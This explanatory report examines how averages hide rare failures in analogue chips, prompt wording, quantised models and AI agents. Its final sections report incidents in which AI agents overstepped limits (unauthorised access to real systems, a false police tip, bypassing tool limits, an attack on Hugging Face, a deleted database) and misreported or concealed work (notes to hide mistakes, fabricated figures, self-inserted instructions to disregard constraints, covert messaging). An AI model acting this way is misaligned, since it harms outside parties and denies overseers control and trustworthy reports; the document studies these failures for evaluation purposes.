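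The case for searching rather than testing random devices is weaker if the errors are correlated. Suppose a failure requires every setting of the optical processor to be in the worst tenth of its range. With 32 independent, uniform settings, the probability is 10^-32. If all four layers share the same eight settings, it is 10^-8, or one device in 100 million. Roy and colleagues tested this kind of sharing. On two of the three tasks where they compared the results directly, the error found by search stayed within 2% of its original value, while the worst of 200 random devices became 14% to 48% worse, so random testing came closer to finding the bad devices.

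Correlation doesn't make every bad combination likely, however. The worst combination for a network may have positive errors in some weights and negative errors in others, and a flaw that shifts all the weights in the same direction wouldn't produce it. Engineers would have to measure how errors vary together on real chips to know how much the correlation matters.

Drift is another reason not to rely entirely on the probability of a harmful combination of conductances at manufacture. Yan and colleagues suggested testing every chip's accuracy before use, which would catch bad chips without requiring an estimate of how rare they are. But conductances can drift after the test, so a chip that passes may later move towards a harmful combination. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

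The objection also depends on knowing the distribution of errors. Roy and colleagues argue that a finished device's settings are fixed but unknown, rather than random. If a supplier promises that every device within tolerance will work, a single such device that fails breaks the promise, however unlikely that device is. A customer who accepts a small failure rate can rely on random testing if the sampled devices resemble those the supplier will deliver.

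Limiting the worst-case loss of accuracy can require much tighter manufacturing. To keep the worst accuracy they could find within 5 percentage points of nominal accuracy on CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues had to reduce the permitted weight error from 0.03 to 0.003 for ConvNet and to 0.005 for ResNet-18. Adversarial training relaxed these limits to 0.005 and 0.008, but programming the weights would still take considerably longer than at 0.03. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, the worst accuracy found was below 20% even at a limit of 0.001. Because these limits come from searches, a chip within them could still perform worse than any found, and only verification could rule that out.

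## Language models under reworded prompts and compressed weights

No specification limits how a prompt may be worded, and nobody can list every wording that a language model ought to handle. Testers therefore pick a sample of prompts that should all get the same answer and compare the results. Developers also deliberately round a model's weights to save memory, and they usually check the effect by comparing average accuracy before and after.

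### Four ways to score a set of prompts

To measure prompt sensitivity, testers ask a model the same questions using n versions of a prompt, which may differ in layout, spelling, wording or standing instructions. They then summarise the n accuracies by their mean, standard deviation, spread (best minus worst) or minimum.

The choice of summary statistic matters even with ten prompts. Suppose one model scores 70% on nine prompts and 40% on the tenth, while another scores 76% on five prompts and 58% on the other five. Both have a mean of 67% and a standard deviation of 9.5 points. But the spread between best and worst accuracy is 30 points for the first model and 18 for the second, and their worst accuracies are 40% and 58%.

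*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) made the spread a common measure. Its tool, FormatSpread, uses rules to generate layouts that keep the same words but differ in spacing, capital letters, separators and the numbering of options. With ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median spread across several models was 7.5 points, and LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of up to 76. With 320 layouts per task, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

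Running every question with all 320 layouts would have taken too much computation. FormatSpread uses half its computing budget to search for the best layout and half to search for the worst, and it tests the layouts that look most promising in each search on more questions. Sclar and colleagues describe their ten-layout results as lower bounds, since an untested layout could be better or worse than all those in the sample.

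### Typos, padding and paraphrases in newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, two of them commercial (Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5). It altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most harmful alteration of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

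| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding with symbols | Added context | Paraphrase | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

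The newer commercial models still lost several points to typos and spacing changes. GPT-5 might have done better with its usual amount of reasoning. When Claude wrote out its reasoning first, its average loss under three word-level alterations fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Ranking all eight models by their worst column instead of the mean in the last column would swap only Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are 0.05 points apart. Testing with a single prompt is riskier than relying on this mean, because one alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

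Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness as Wang did, but used different prompts instead of repeated answers. Differences between prompts accounted for about half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because they ran each prompt only once, so some of the variation attributed to prompts may be due to chance.

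Alterations can also do more harm together than separately, as the two errors in the invented chip did. Pairs of alterations reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test by up to about 45%, far more than single alterations did.

### CreditAudit's grades for fluctuation

In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) propose reporting how much a model's score fluctuates alongside its average score. They tested 13 models with ten system instructions, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. These included instructions to answer briefly, check carefully or give only the letter of the chosen option. Each model answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, and its overall score under an instruction was the mean of the three accuracies.

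Each model's grade depends on the standard deviation of its ten overall scores. The steadiest quarter of models get AAA, the next two quarters get AA and A, and the least steady quarter get BBB. GLM-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had similar averages, 66.8% and 67.3%, but their standard deviations were 1.51 and 2.63 points, so they received AA and BBB. The grades are relative, so some models would get BBB even if all 13 were very steady.

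The full results show a much more serious failure than the standard deviation of 2.63 suggests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Flash-Lite scored between 71% and 77% with eight of the instructions but only 51% and 45% with the other two. Its overall score was still 63.3% with each of those two because it scored higher than usual on the other benchmarks. Part of the cause may be the scoring program, which has to find the chosen option in the model's text. But software that relies on the same format would also fail on answers the program could not read.

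Seed-1.6-Flash, the steadiest model by this measure, also had changes that offset each other. Between the first two instructions, its accuracy fell nine points on TruthfulQA but rose four on GPQA and two on MMLU-Pro, so its overall score moved by only one point.

For agents and high-stakes uses, Song and colleagues recommend first selecting models with low fluctuation, then choosing the one with the best average. This can lead to a poor choice. Qwen3-32B was rated AAA, but its best overall score, 61.0%, was lower than Flash-Lite's worst, 63.3%, so Flash-Lite was better overall under every instruction tested. A buyer who cared only about MMLU-Pro might still prefer Qwen3-32B, which never scored below 57% on it.

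### A separator that halves accuracy

Many benchmarks put a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between these examples, trying 30 symbols and punctuation marks. MMLU accuracy varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the character, they could rank any of these models first.

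GPT-4o's accuracy across the 30 characters averaged 69.30%, with a standard deviation of 8.80 points. It was highest with "@" (78.59%) and lowest with "?" (32.97%). The lowest result is 4.1 standard deviations below the mean, and a normal distribution would produce one that low only about once in 50,000 draws. This result also accounts for more than half of the variance, so the standard deviation mostly reflects a single failure, but readers can't tell from the standard deviation alone that there was only one.

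Some studies remove such results. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) used 61 kinds of prompt to test models that handle images and video, and discarded the best and worst 10% of results before calculating each model's average. This is reasonable for its prompts, one of which tells the model to act as a careless student. But the same rule would discard the result for the question mark among GPT-4o's 30 separators.

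A developer who finds a bad separator in testing can often avoid it. Su and colleagues found that naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy by 14.2 points. They recommend a line break or an exclamation mark when the prompt does not name the separator.

### Stable scores with unstable answers

Some prompt sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they chose Gemma-2's answer by comparing the probabilities of the options, its accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged Gemma-2's written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of rigid scoring.

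The paper's own human evaluation shows more variation in individual answers. Annotators judged Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the science questions under all 12 templates. Correctness stayed the same across templates for 86% of the questions, so about seven of the 50 changed at least once, although accuracy had hardly moved. In samples from all six benchmarks, correctness stayed the same for 73%.

A template rarely helps or harms every question equally. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) attributes 54% of the variation in results for individual examples to the interaction between the wording and the example. One wording may help with one question and harm another, while a different wording does the reverse. Averaging over questions before comparing templates cancels much of this interaction.

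### Reworded medical questions

A stable average is less reassuring if the answers that change are medical advice. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 medical exam questions per condition. Some versions of the questions replaced words with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and others rearranged the sentences. The share of valid responses was 98% to 99% with the original wording, about 96% with synonyms and 93% to 95% with rearranged sentences.

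These figures do not measure rates of clinical harm. The formula counts valid responses, but the worked example also treats a wrong diagnosis as a failure, so a drop could come from bad formatting or a wrong diagnosis. The other main scores measure the response's similarity to a reference text. In the worked example, a model changed a correct diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary oedema, and its answer received similarity scores of 0.67 and 0.62, which the study's scale classes as "mild sensitivity". Alkaeed acknowledges that such scores can miss a negation, which may reverse the meaning of a clinical statement.

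### Does robustness follow from accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) that models become robust to rewording once they master a task, so researchers may not need to measure robustness as much. They tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, with 100 questions from each and 24 versions of the prompt and settings. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

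Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure. When models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, their accuracy was 95% to 97%, and 81% to 94% of their answers never changed. If errors had occurred independently at random, only 33% to 54% would have stayed the same. These results are strong evidence that models are more consistent on tasks they do well.

The correlation between accuracy and consistency partly reflects large differences between tasks, which ranged from very easy to very hard, with accuracies from 34% to 97%. Models with similar accuracy on the same task could still differ widely in consistency, so the correlation does not show that accuracy can replace a robustness test. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the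 smaller one on 56%.

Sadrieh similarly found that adding more wordings of each instruction to the training data raised accuracy the most but did not reliably make results for individual examples steadier. Another method identified weights that different wordings would change in opposite directions and resolved the conflict before updating them. In fully retrained models, this nearly halved the variance for individual examples with little loss of accuracy.

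A model can also be consistent while getting most answers wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues include results from a separate benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how little a model's score on each example varies. On the benchmark's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness (0.63) and the lowest accuracy (4%) of 14 models.

The study's measure would also be unlikely to detect a rare failure. Each model gave 2,400 answers per dataset. Even if these were independent tests, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would have only a 21% chance of appearing, and one that occurs once in a million would have a 0.24% chance. The tests were not independent, because the 24 versions included only two wordings of the instructions, combined with different numbers of examples, random characters and sampling settings. A rare failure that did appear would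 lower the score by one question in 100, the same as a harmless change of answer. The results therefore do not support the study's suggestion that models are ready for deployment on the tasks they have mastered, at least where a rare mistake could do serious harm.

### The worst of ten or a hundred prompts

Reporting the worst prompt does not solve this problem. By the Wilks rule, the worst of ten random prompts is, with 95% confidence, at least as bad as the 26th percentile of all wordings. With 100 prompts, the bound is about the 3rd percentile, and with 320, the number FormatSpread used for GPT-3.5, it is about the 1st. These figures assume that the prompts are drawn at random from the wordings users will type. Most studies instead choose prompts by hand or have another model write them, so even these weak guarantees may not hold in use.

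A sample of 100 wordings has a 0.01% chance of including one that only one user in a million would choose. The forecasting method described earlier is meant to account for such rare wordings by extrapolating from small query sets.

Like the mean, the standard deviation is poorly suited to such failures because it is computed from an average, the mean squared deviation. Suppose a model's accuracy across wordings has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and one wording in a million reduces accuracy to zero. Even if a tester could run every wording, the bad one would lower the mean by only 0.00007 points and raise the standard deviation by about 0.001 points.

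Each prompt's accuracy is also an average over questions. If one wording leads to a single dangerous answer in a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that answer lowers the prompt's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the prompt probably won't have the lowest accuracy in the set. Finding such an answer requires checking each combination of question and wording separately.

### Rounding the weights

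Changing the weights raises the same problem even when the prompt stays fixed. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and can run on smaller computers. Going from 16 bits to four reduces the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16. Rounding therefore changes most weights slightly, as device errors do on an analogue chip, but everyone who downloads the same quantised file gets the same errors.

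To measure the effect, a tester pairs each answer from the quantised model with the original model's answer to the same question. Let G be the share of answers that change from wrong to right, and L the share that change from right to wrong. As *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) sets out,

change in accuracy = G − L

flip rate = G + L

The flip rate counts every answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while accuracy stays the same if equal numbers change in each direction. Suppose a model strongly favors one answer on 900 of 1,000 questions. On the other 100, it gives nearly equal probability to the right answer and a wrong one, and it gets 50 of them right. If rounding the weights then settles each near-tie at random, about 25 right answers become wrong and about 25 wrong answers become right. Accuracy stays about the same, but the flip rate is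 about 5%. If the losses concern drug doses and the gains concern film trivia, the model has become more dangerous despite similar accuracy.

In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. Rounding its weights to four bits changed 265 of 9,000 answers but barely affected accuracy, so the model must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Even when an answer had not yet changed, the scores for "yes" and "no" could shift towards those the model gave when an average image representation replaced the real image, as if the picture mattered less.

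### Biased answers that cancel out

The same cancellation can hide changes in safety behaviour. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantised versions on 13 datasets that test for social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even when the overall bias score had not changed significantly.

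The 21% figure comes from a dataset of free-text conversations, where a safety classifier labeled replies as biased or unbiased. The classifier had poor precision on two of the other free-text datasets, so some of these switches may be classification errors. But 13% to 14% of responses also changed on two multiple-choice datasets, which did not need the classifier.

Uncertain answers changed most often, as expected from the near-tie example. On most datasets, 10% to 20% of high-uncertainty responses changed, compared with fewer than 2% of low-uncertainty ones. Four-bit versions changed four to six times as many responses as eight-bit versions. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

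Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, so an overall score could look neutral while one group was treated worse. Reporting results for each group would reveal this.

A flip count still covers only a sample of answers. If none of 9,000 paired answers changed from safe to dangerous, the true rate of such changes could be as high as about one in 3,000 by the 3/n rule, even on questions like those in the test.

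### How many flips does quantisation cause?

Restarting a model, running it with different software, or changing how many requests it processes together can also cause flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work that counts these flips first, as a baseline, and attributes only the excess to quantisation. Without such a baseline, researchers may mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the compressed weights.

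Losing accuracy also produces flips by itself. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested whether quantisation makes small models more sensitive to the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. For comparison, it took the original model's answers and replaced a fraction r of them with random guesses, independently for each order. With four options,

r = (original accuracy − quantised accuracy) / (original accuracy − 0.25)

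For example, if accuracy fell from 65% to 61%, r would be 10%. This gives the original model the same accuracy as the quantised one without rounding any weights.

The two quantised models changed their answers between orders less often than this comparison predicted, so quantisation appeared to add no sensitivity beyond what the lost accuracy would explain. The paper calls this weak evidence because a real model, unlike random guessing, often repeats the same wrong answer in every order. The comparison also can't rule out harmful flips when accuracy stays the same, because r is then zero and the comparison predicts no extra flips.

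## Consistency and rule violations in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's booking system, to carry out a task in several steps. It can move money, cancel flights or delete files, so its mistakes may be harder to undo than a wrong answer in a benchmark. Testers usually report the share of tasks an agent completes. That average doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same task, or how much damage it does when it fails.

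### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two scores describe repeated runs of the same task:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed.

If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A benchmark score is the mean over all tasks. The two scores can rank agents in opposite orders even when their average success is the same:

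| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

These are the extremes, because an agent with average success a has a pass^k between a^k and a. A programmer who can test eight versions of code and keep one that works will care about pass@8, while a company whose agent handles refunds unattended will care more about pass^8. However, a higher pass^8 doesn't mean fewer failures. If all tasks are equally common, both agents fail one run in ten, but the company could find the impossible task in testing and give it to a person.

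*AgentWorld* (2026) estimates pass^k for an agent with c successes in n runs by dividing the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Eight successes in ten runs give a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. This is misleading, since an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 17% of the time. The formula is correct on average, but for one task and ten runs it can only return 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. A precise estimate requires many tasks, or many more runs than k.

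*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also sorts tasks by whether the agent solves them in every run, in some runs or in none. With five runs per task, the agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would solve about 59% of tasks in every run and nearly all the others in some runs. The other agent would solve each task either in every run or in none.

### How Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models

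In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

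They ran every task five times. GPT-4o then wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In further tests, they changed the format of data such as dates and made tool calls fail at random. Where a model allowed it, they switched off random sampling, so the remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding and server load. They warn that switching off sampling may lead them to overestimate the reliability of agents that use it.

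They calculated twelve scores, all between 0 and 1, with higher values being better. Outcome consistency depends on p̂, the share of a task's five runs that succeeded:

outcome consistency = mean over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four agree, and 0.04 if only three do. Prompt robustness compares two accuracies:

prompt robustness = accuracy with reworded tasks / accuracy with original tasks, capped at 1

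GPT-4o also read the records of the runs and looked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a cancellation that the customer had not confirmed. Two scores summarise its findings:

compliance = share of tasks with no violation

harm score = 1 − mean severity of the worst violation, over the tasks that have one

Severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one.

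The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency covers the agent's choice of actions and use of resources as well as its outcomes. Robustness covers rewordings, tool faults and format changes. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success.

### Small gains in reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. The study's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Five of the 15 agents, identified here by their rank on overall reliability, show how differently the separate scores behave:

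| Rank | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Compliance | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 49.9% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The least accurate agent is more consistent than all but four of the others, mainly because it keeps failing the same tasks. Weak agents can therefore start with high consistency scores, which have less room to improve than their accuracy scores. This may partly explain why reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

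Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. An early version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task whose five runs didn't all agree. The corrected formula describes the five runs well but overestimates the consistency of an inconsistent agent. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a true consistency of 0 but would score 0.2 on average with five runs per task. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

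Agents coped well with tool faults but less well with rewordings, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. The design of the fault test may explain part of this. Faults affect 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. The near-perfect fault scores are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than they would be if agents saw errors on 20% of calls.

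Recent models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. On the tracker, however, ten of the 15 agents have harm scores of 0.50 or less, so their violations averaged at least medium severity. The study also labeled errors as medium if GPT-4o rated them 6 to 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, although GPT-4o's instructions defined that range as high and gave exposure of personal data as an example.

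### Why safety is not part of the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues leave compliance and harm out of the overall reliability score because violations are rare and averaging can hide them. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. If safety counted for a quarter of the score, a drop in the safety score from 1 to 0.9 would lower the total by only 0.025, and slightly better handling of typos could make up for it. They recommend a hard constraint against any deterioration in safety instead.

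The results for the agents ranked second and third support this decision. Their overall scores are 0.86 and 0.85, but the second-ranked agent broke a rule in 6% of tasks and the third-ranked agent in 1%. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would slightly prefer the agent with more violations.

Yet the separate safety score is still an average:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

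The score equals one minus the mean severity over all tasks, counting tasks without a violation as zero. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a trivial violation in 4%. Expected shortfall over the worst 1% of tasks would distinguish the two agents. So would reporting compliance and harm separately, which the study also does, although even the harm score gives a catastrophe only four times the weight of a trivial violation.

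### What five runs per task can miss

The robustness scores are ratios of average accuracies, so gains on some tasks cancel losses on others, as they do in the average accuracy of a compressed model. If new wording made an agent fail four airline tasks it had completed and complete four it had failed, its prompt robustness would be a perfect 1. The score would stay at 1 even if the new wording also led the agent to cancel the wrong customer's flight in a task it failed under both wordings.

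Five runs are also too few to estimate an agent's failure rate on a single task precisely. If all five succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

Pooling the tasks doesn't make the study large enough to find rare violations either. Five runs of 26 tasks are 130 runs, and five runs of 165 tasks are 825. Even if none of these runs had a violation, the zero-failure bound for ordinary tests means the violation rates could still be as high as 2.3% and 0.36%. These limits are too low, because repeated runs of one task aren't independent samples of what customers will ask. If each task counts only once, the limits rise to about 11% and 1.8%. The aviation standard that Rabanser and colleagues cite as a model allows one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

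They acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of agents' work, that they tested each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, and that a language model judged the violations. More runs would reduce sampling error but would not correct for a judge that consistently misses one kind of violation.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability, because two agents with the same accuracy may differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time. The agents ranked seventh and ninth, for example, have nearly equal accuracy but outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.67. An agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent, so a separate measure would be unnecessary at that limit, but current agents are far from reaching it.

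The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. The six most accurate agents on the tracker also have the highest overall reliability. High accuracy also guarantees some consistency, because an agent with average success a has a true outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

But no such formula limits severity. An agent with 99.9% accuracy still fails 1,000 times in a million runs, and we can't tell from its accuracy whether those failures are typing errors or deleted databases. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They concede that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if the current trend continued linearly, but they don't expect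 it to, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models in the study, were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found inconsistency in later models. Tasks passed on 19.3% of single runs, and all five runs passed in 13.8% of five-run sequences. If every task had the same 19.3% chance, only 0.03% of sequences would have passed all five runs, so success was heavily concentrated in a few tasks. Even so, only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time. Results varied on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. Repeats tended to score lower where the recorded run had succeeded and higher where it had failed, so the average score hardly changed.

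*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks in which they had to decide whether to go ahead, stop or divert the work. On the tasks where agents should stop, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same pass^3 as pass@3, so it either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed on all three. On the tasks where agents should divert, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best reached 0.111. Many of these failures were consistent across all three attempts, so running the task again would rarely have helped. The two 2026 benchmarks use different tasks from GAIA and τ-bench, so they can't show whether consistency has improved since GPT-5.5.

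### Incidents at Anthropic

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their scores could have given warning of several well-known failures, such as when a Replit coding agent deleted a company's database despite instructions not to. This is plausible, but they didn't test that agent. Reports from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 give more recent evidence about rare violations and whether anyone anticipated them.

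In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. In one incident, the model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. The models had received their usual safety training but ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for general release.

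This is a rare case with a published number of runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs. If each incident was a single run, the rate is one in 47,000, with a 95% interval from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. But the total may include runs with no internet connection, in which no such incident could happen, so the rate among connected runs could be much higher.

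The count of incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic later found that its search had missed a set of transcripts (records of what a model did in each run) that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Four incidents in 481 million would be one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the earlier figure. Most of that difference comes from what the company counted as a run, so it is almost no evidence about the models' behaviour.

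In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases. Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted forms on real websites, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on one of their own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier incidents.

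In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which the police system marked as spam. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions prohibited actions such as logging in or sharing personal information but didn't cover submitting forms. The run could therefore have received a perfect compliance score if only those written rules were checked. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. A serious failure during a test can go unnoticed for two months if the scoring measures something else.

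According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds to thousands of times, which reveals rare behaviour as well as typical performance. This is far more informative than five runs, but the range is too wide to calculate a failure rate. One false submission would be 0.33% of 300 runs or 0.03% of 3,000. Mint reports that an unreleased model submitted a real government form several times during the same evaluation.

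Earlier monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that ran commands on the outside server, had shown this general kind of behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for the model, lists circumvention of restrictions in less than 0.01% of its completions. Even a rate that low could mean many cases in heavy use, and it does not show how serious the worst of them will be.

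Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has also built a detector that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These measures can limit the damage from a failure even when nobody knows how often it occurs.

### Incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known case is from July 2026, when its agents escaped the company's control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI and two independent research firms later published technical reports on the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI had not noticed the attack and learned of it from Hugging Face weeks later.

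IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) summarises six more cases that OpenAI published in September, most of them from development and testing. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote themselves notes that included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. Another model used a credential without permission, failed to find the figures a user had asked for, and made them up.

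A third model found the right answer to a question about lakes, then uploaded a file to the internet without asking so it could cite the file as a source. A benchmark that checked only the answer would have counted that run as a success. If the model did the same thing every time, its pass^k would be 100%.

The reports can't be used to calculate rates. In one case, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions to itself, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. That would be 2.7% of 1,000 summaries but 0.0003% of ten million. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI said that the reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

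OpenAI already knew about some of this behaviour. One of the September reports, about models that used an internal software repository to exchange messages, also covers an earlier case in which a model uploaded files to a repository. Global News reports that OpenAI had also known about its agents' takeover of a disused German wiki in the spring. The company said it hadn't disclosed the takeover because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported. In October, OpenAI published four further cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

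Published incident counts are a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will have a higher count than one that doesn't. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference doesn't show whether Anthropic's models misbehave more often. METR also notes that many public descriptions contain too little information to judge an incident's severity easily.
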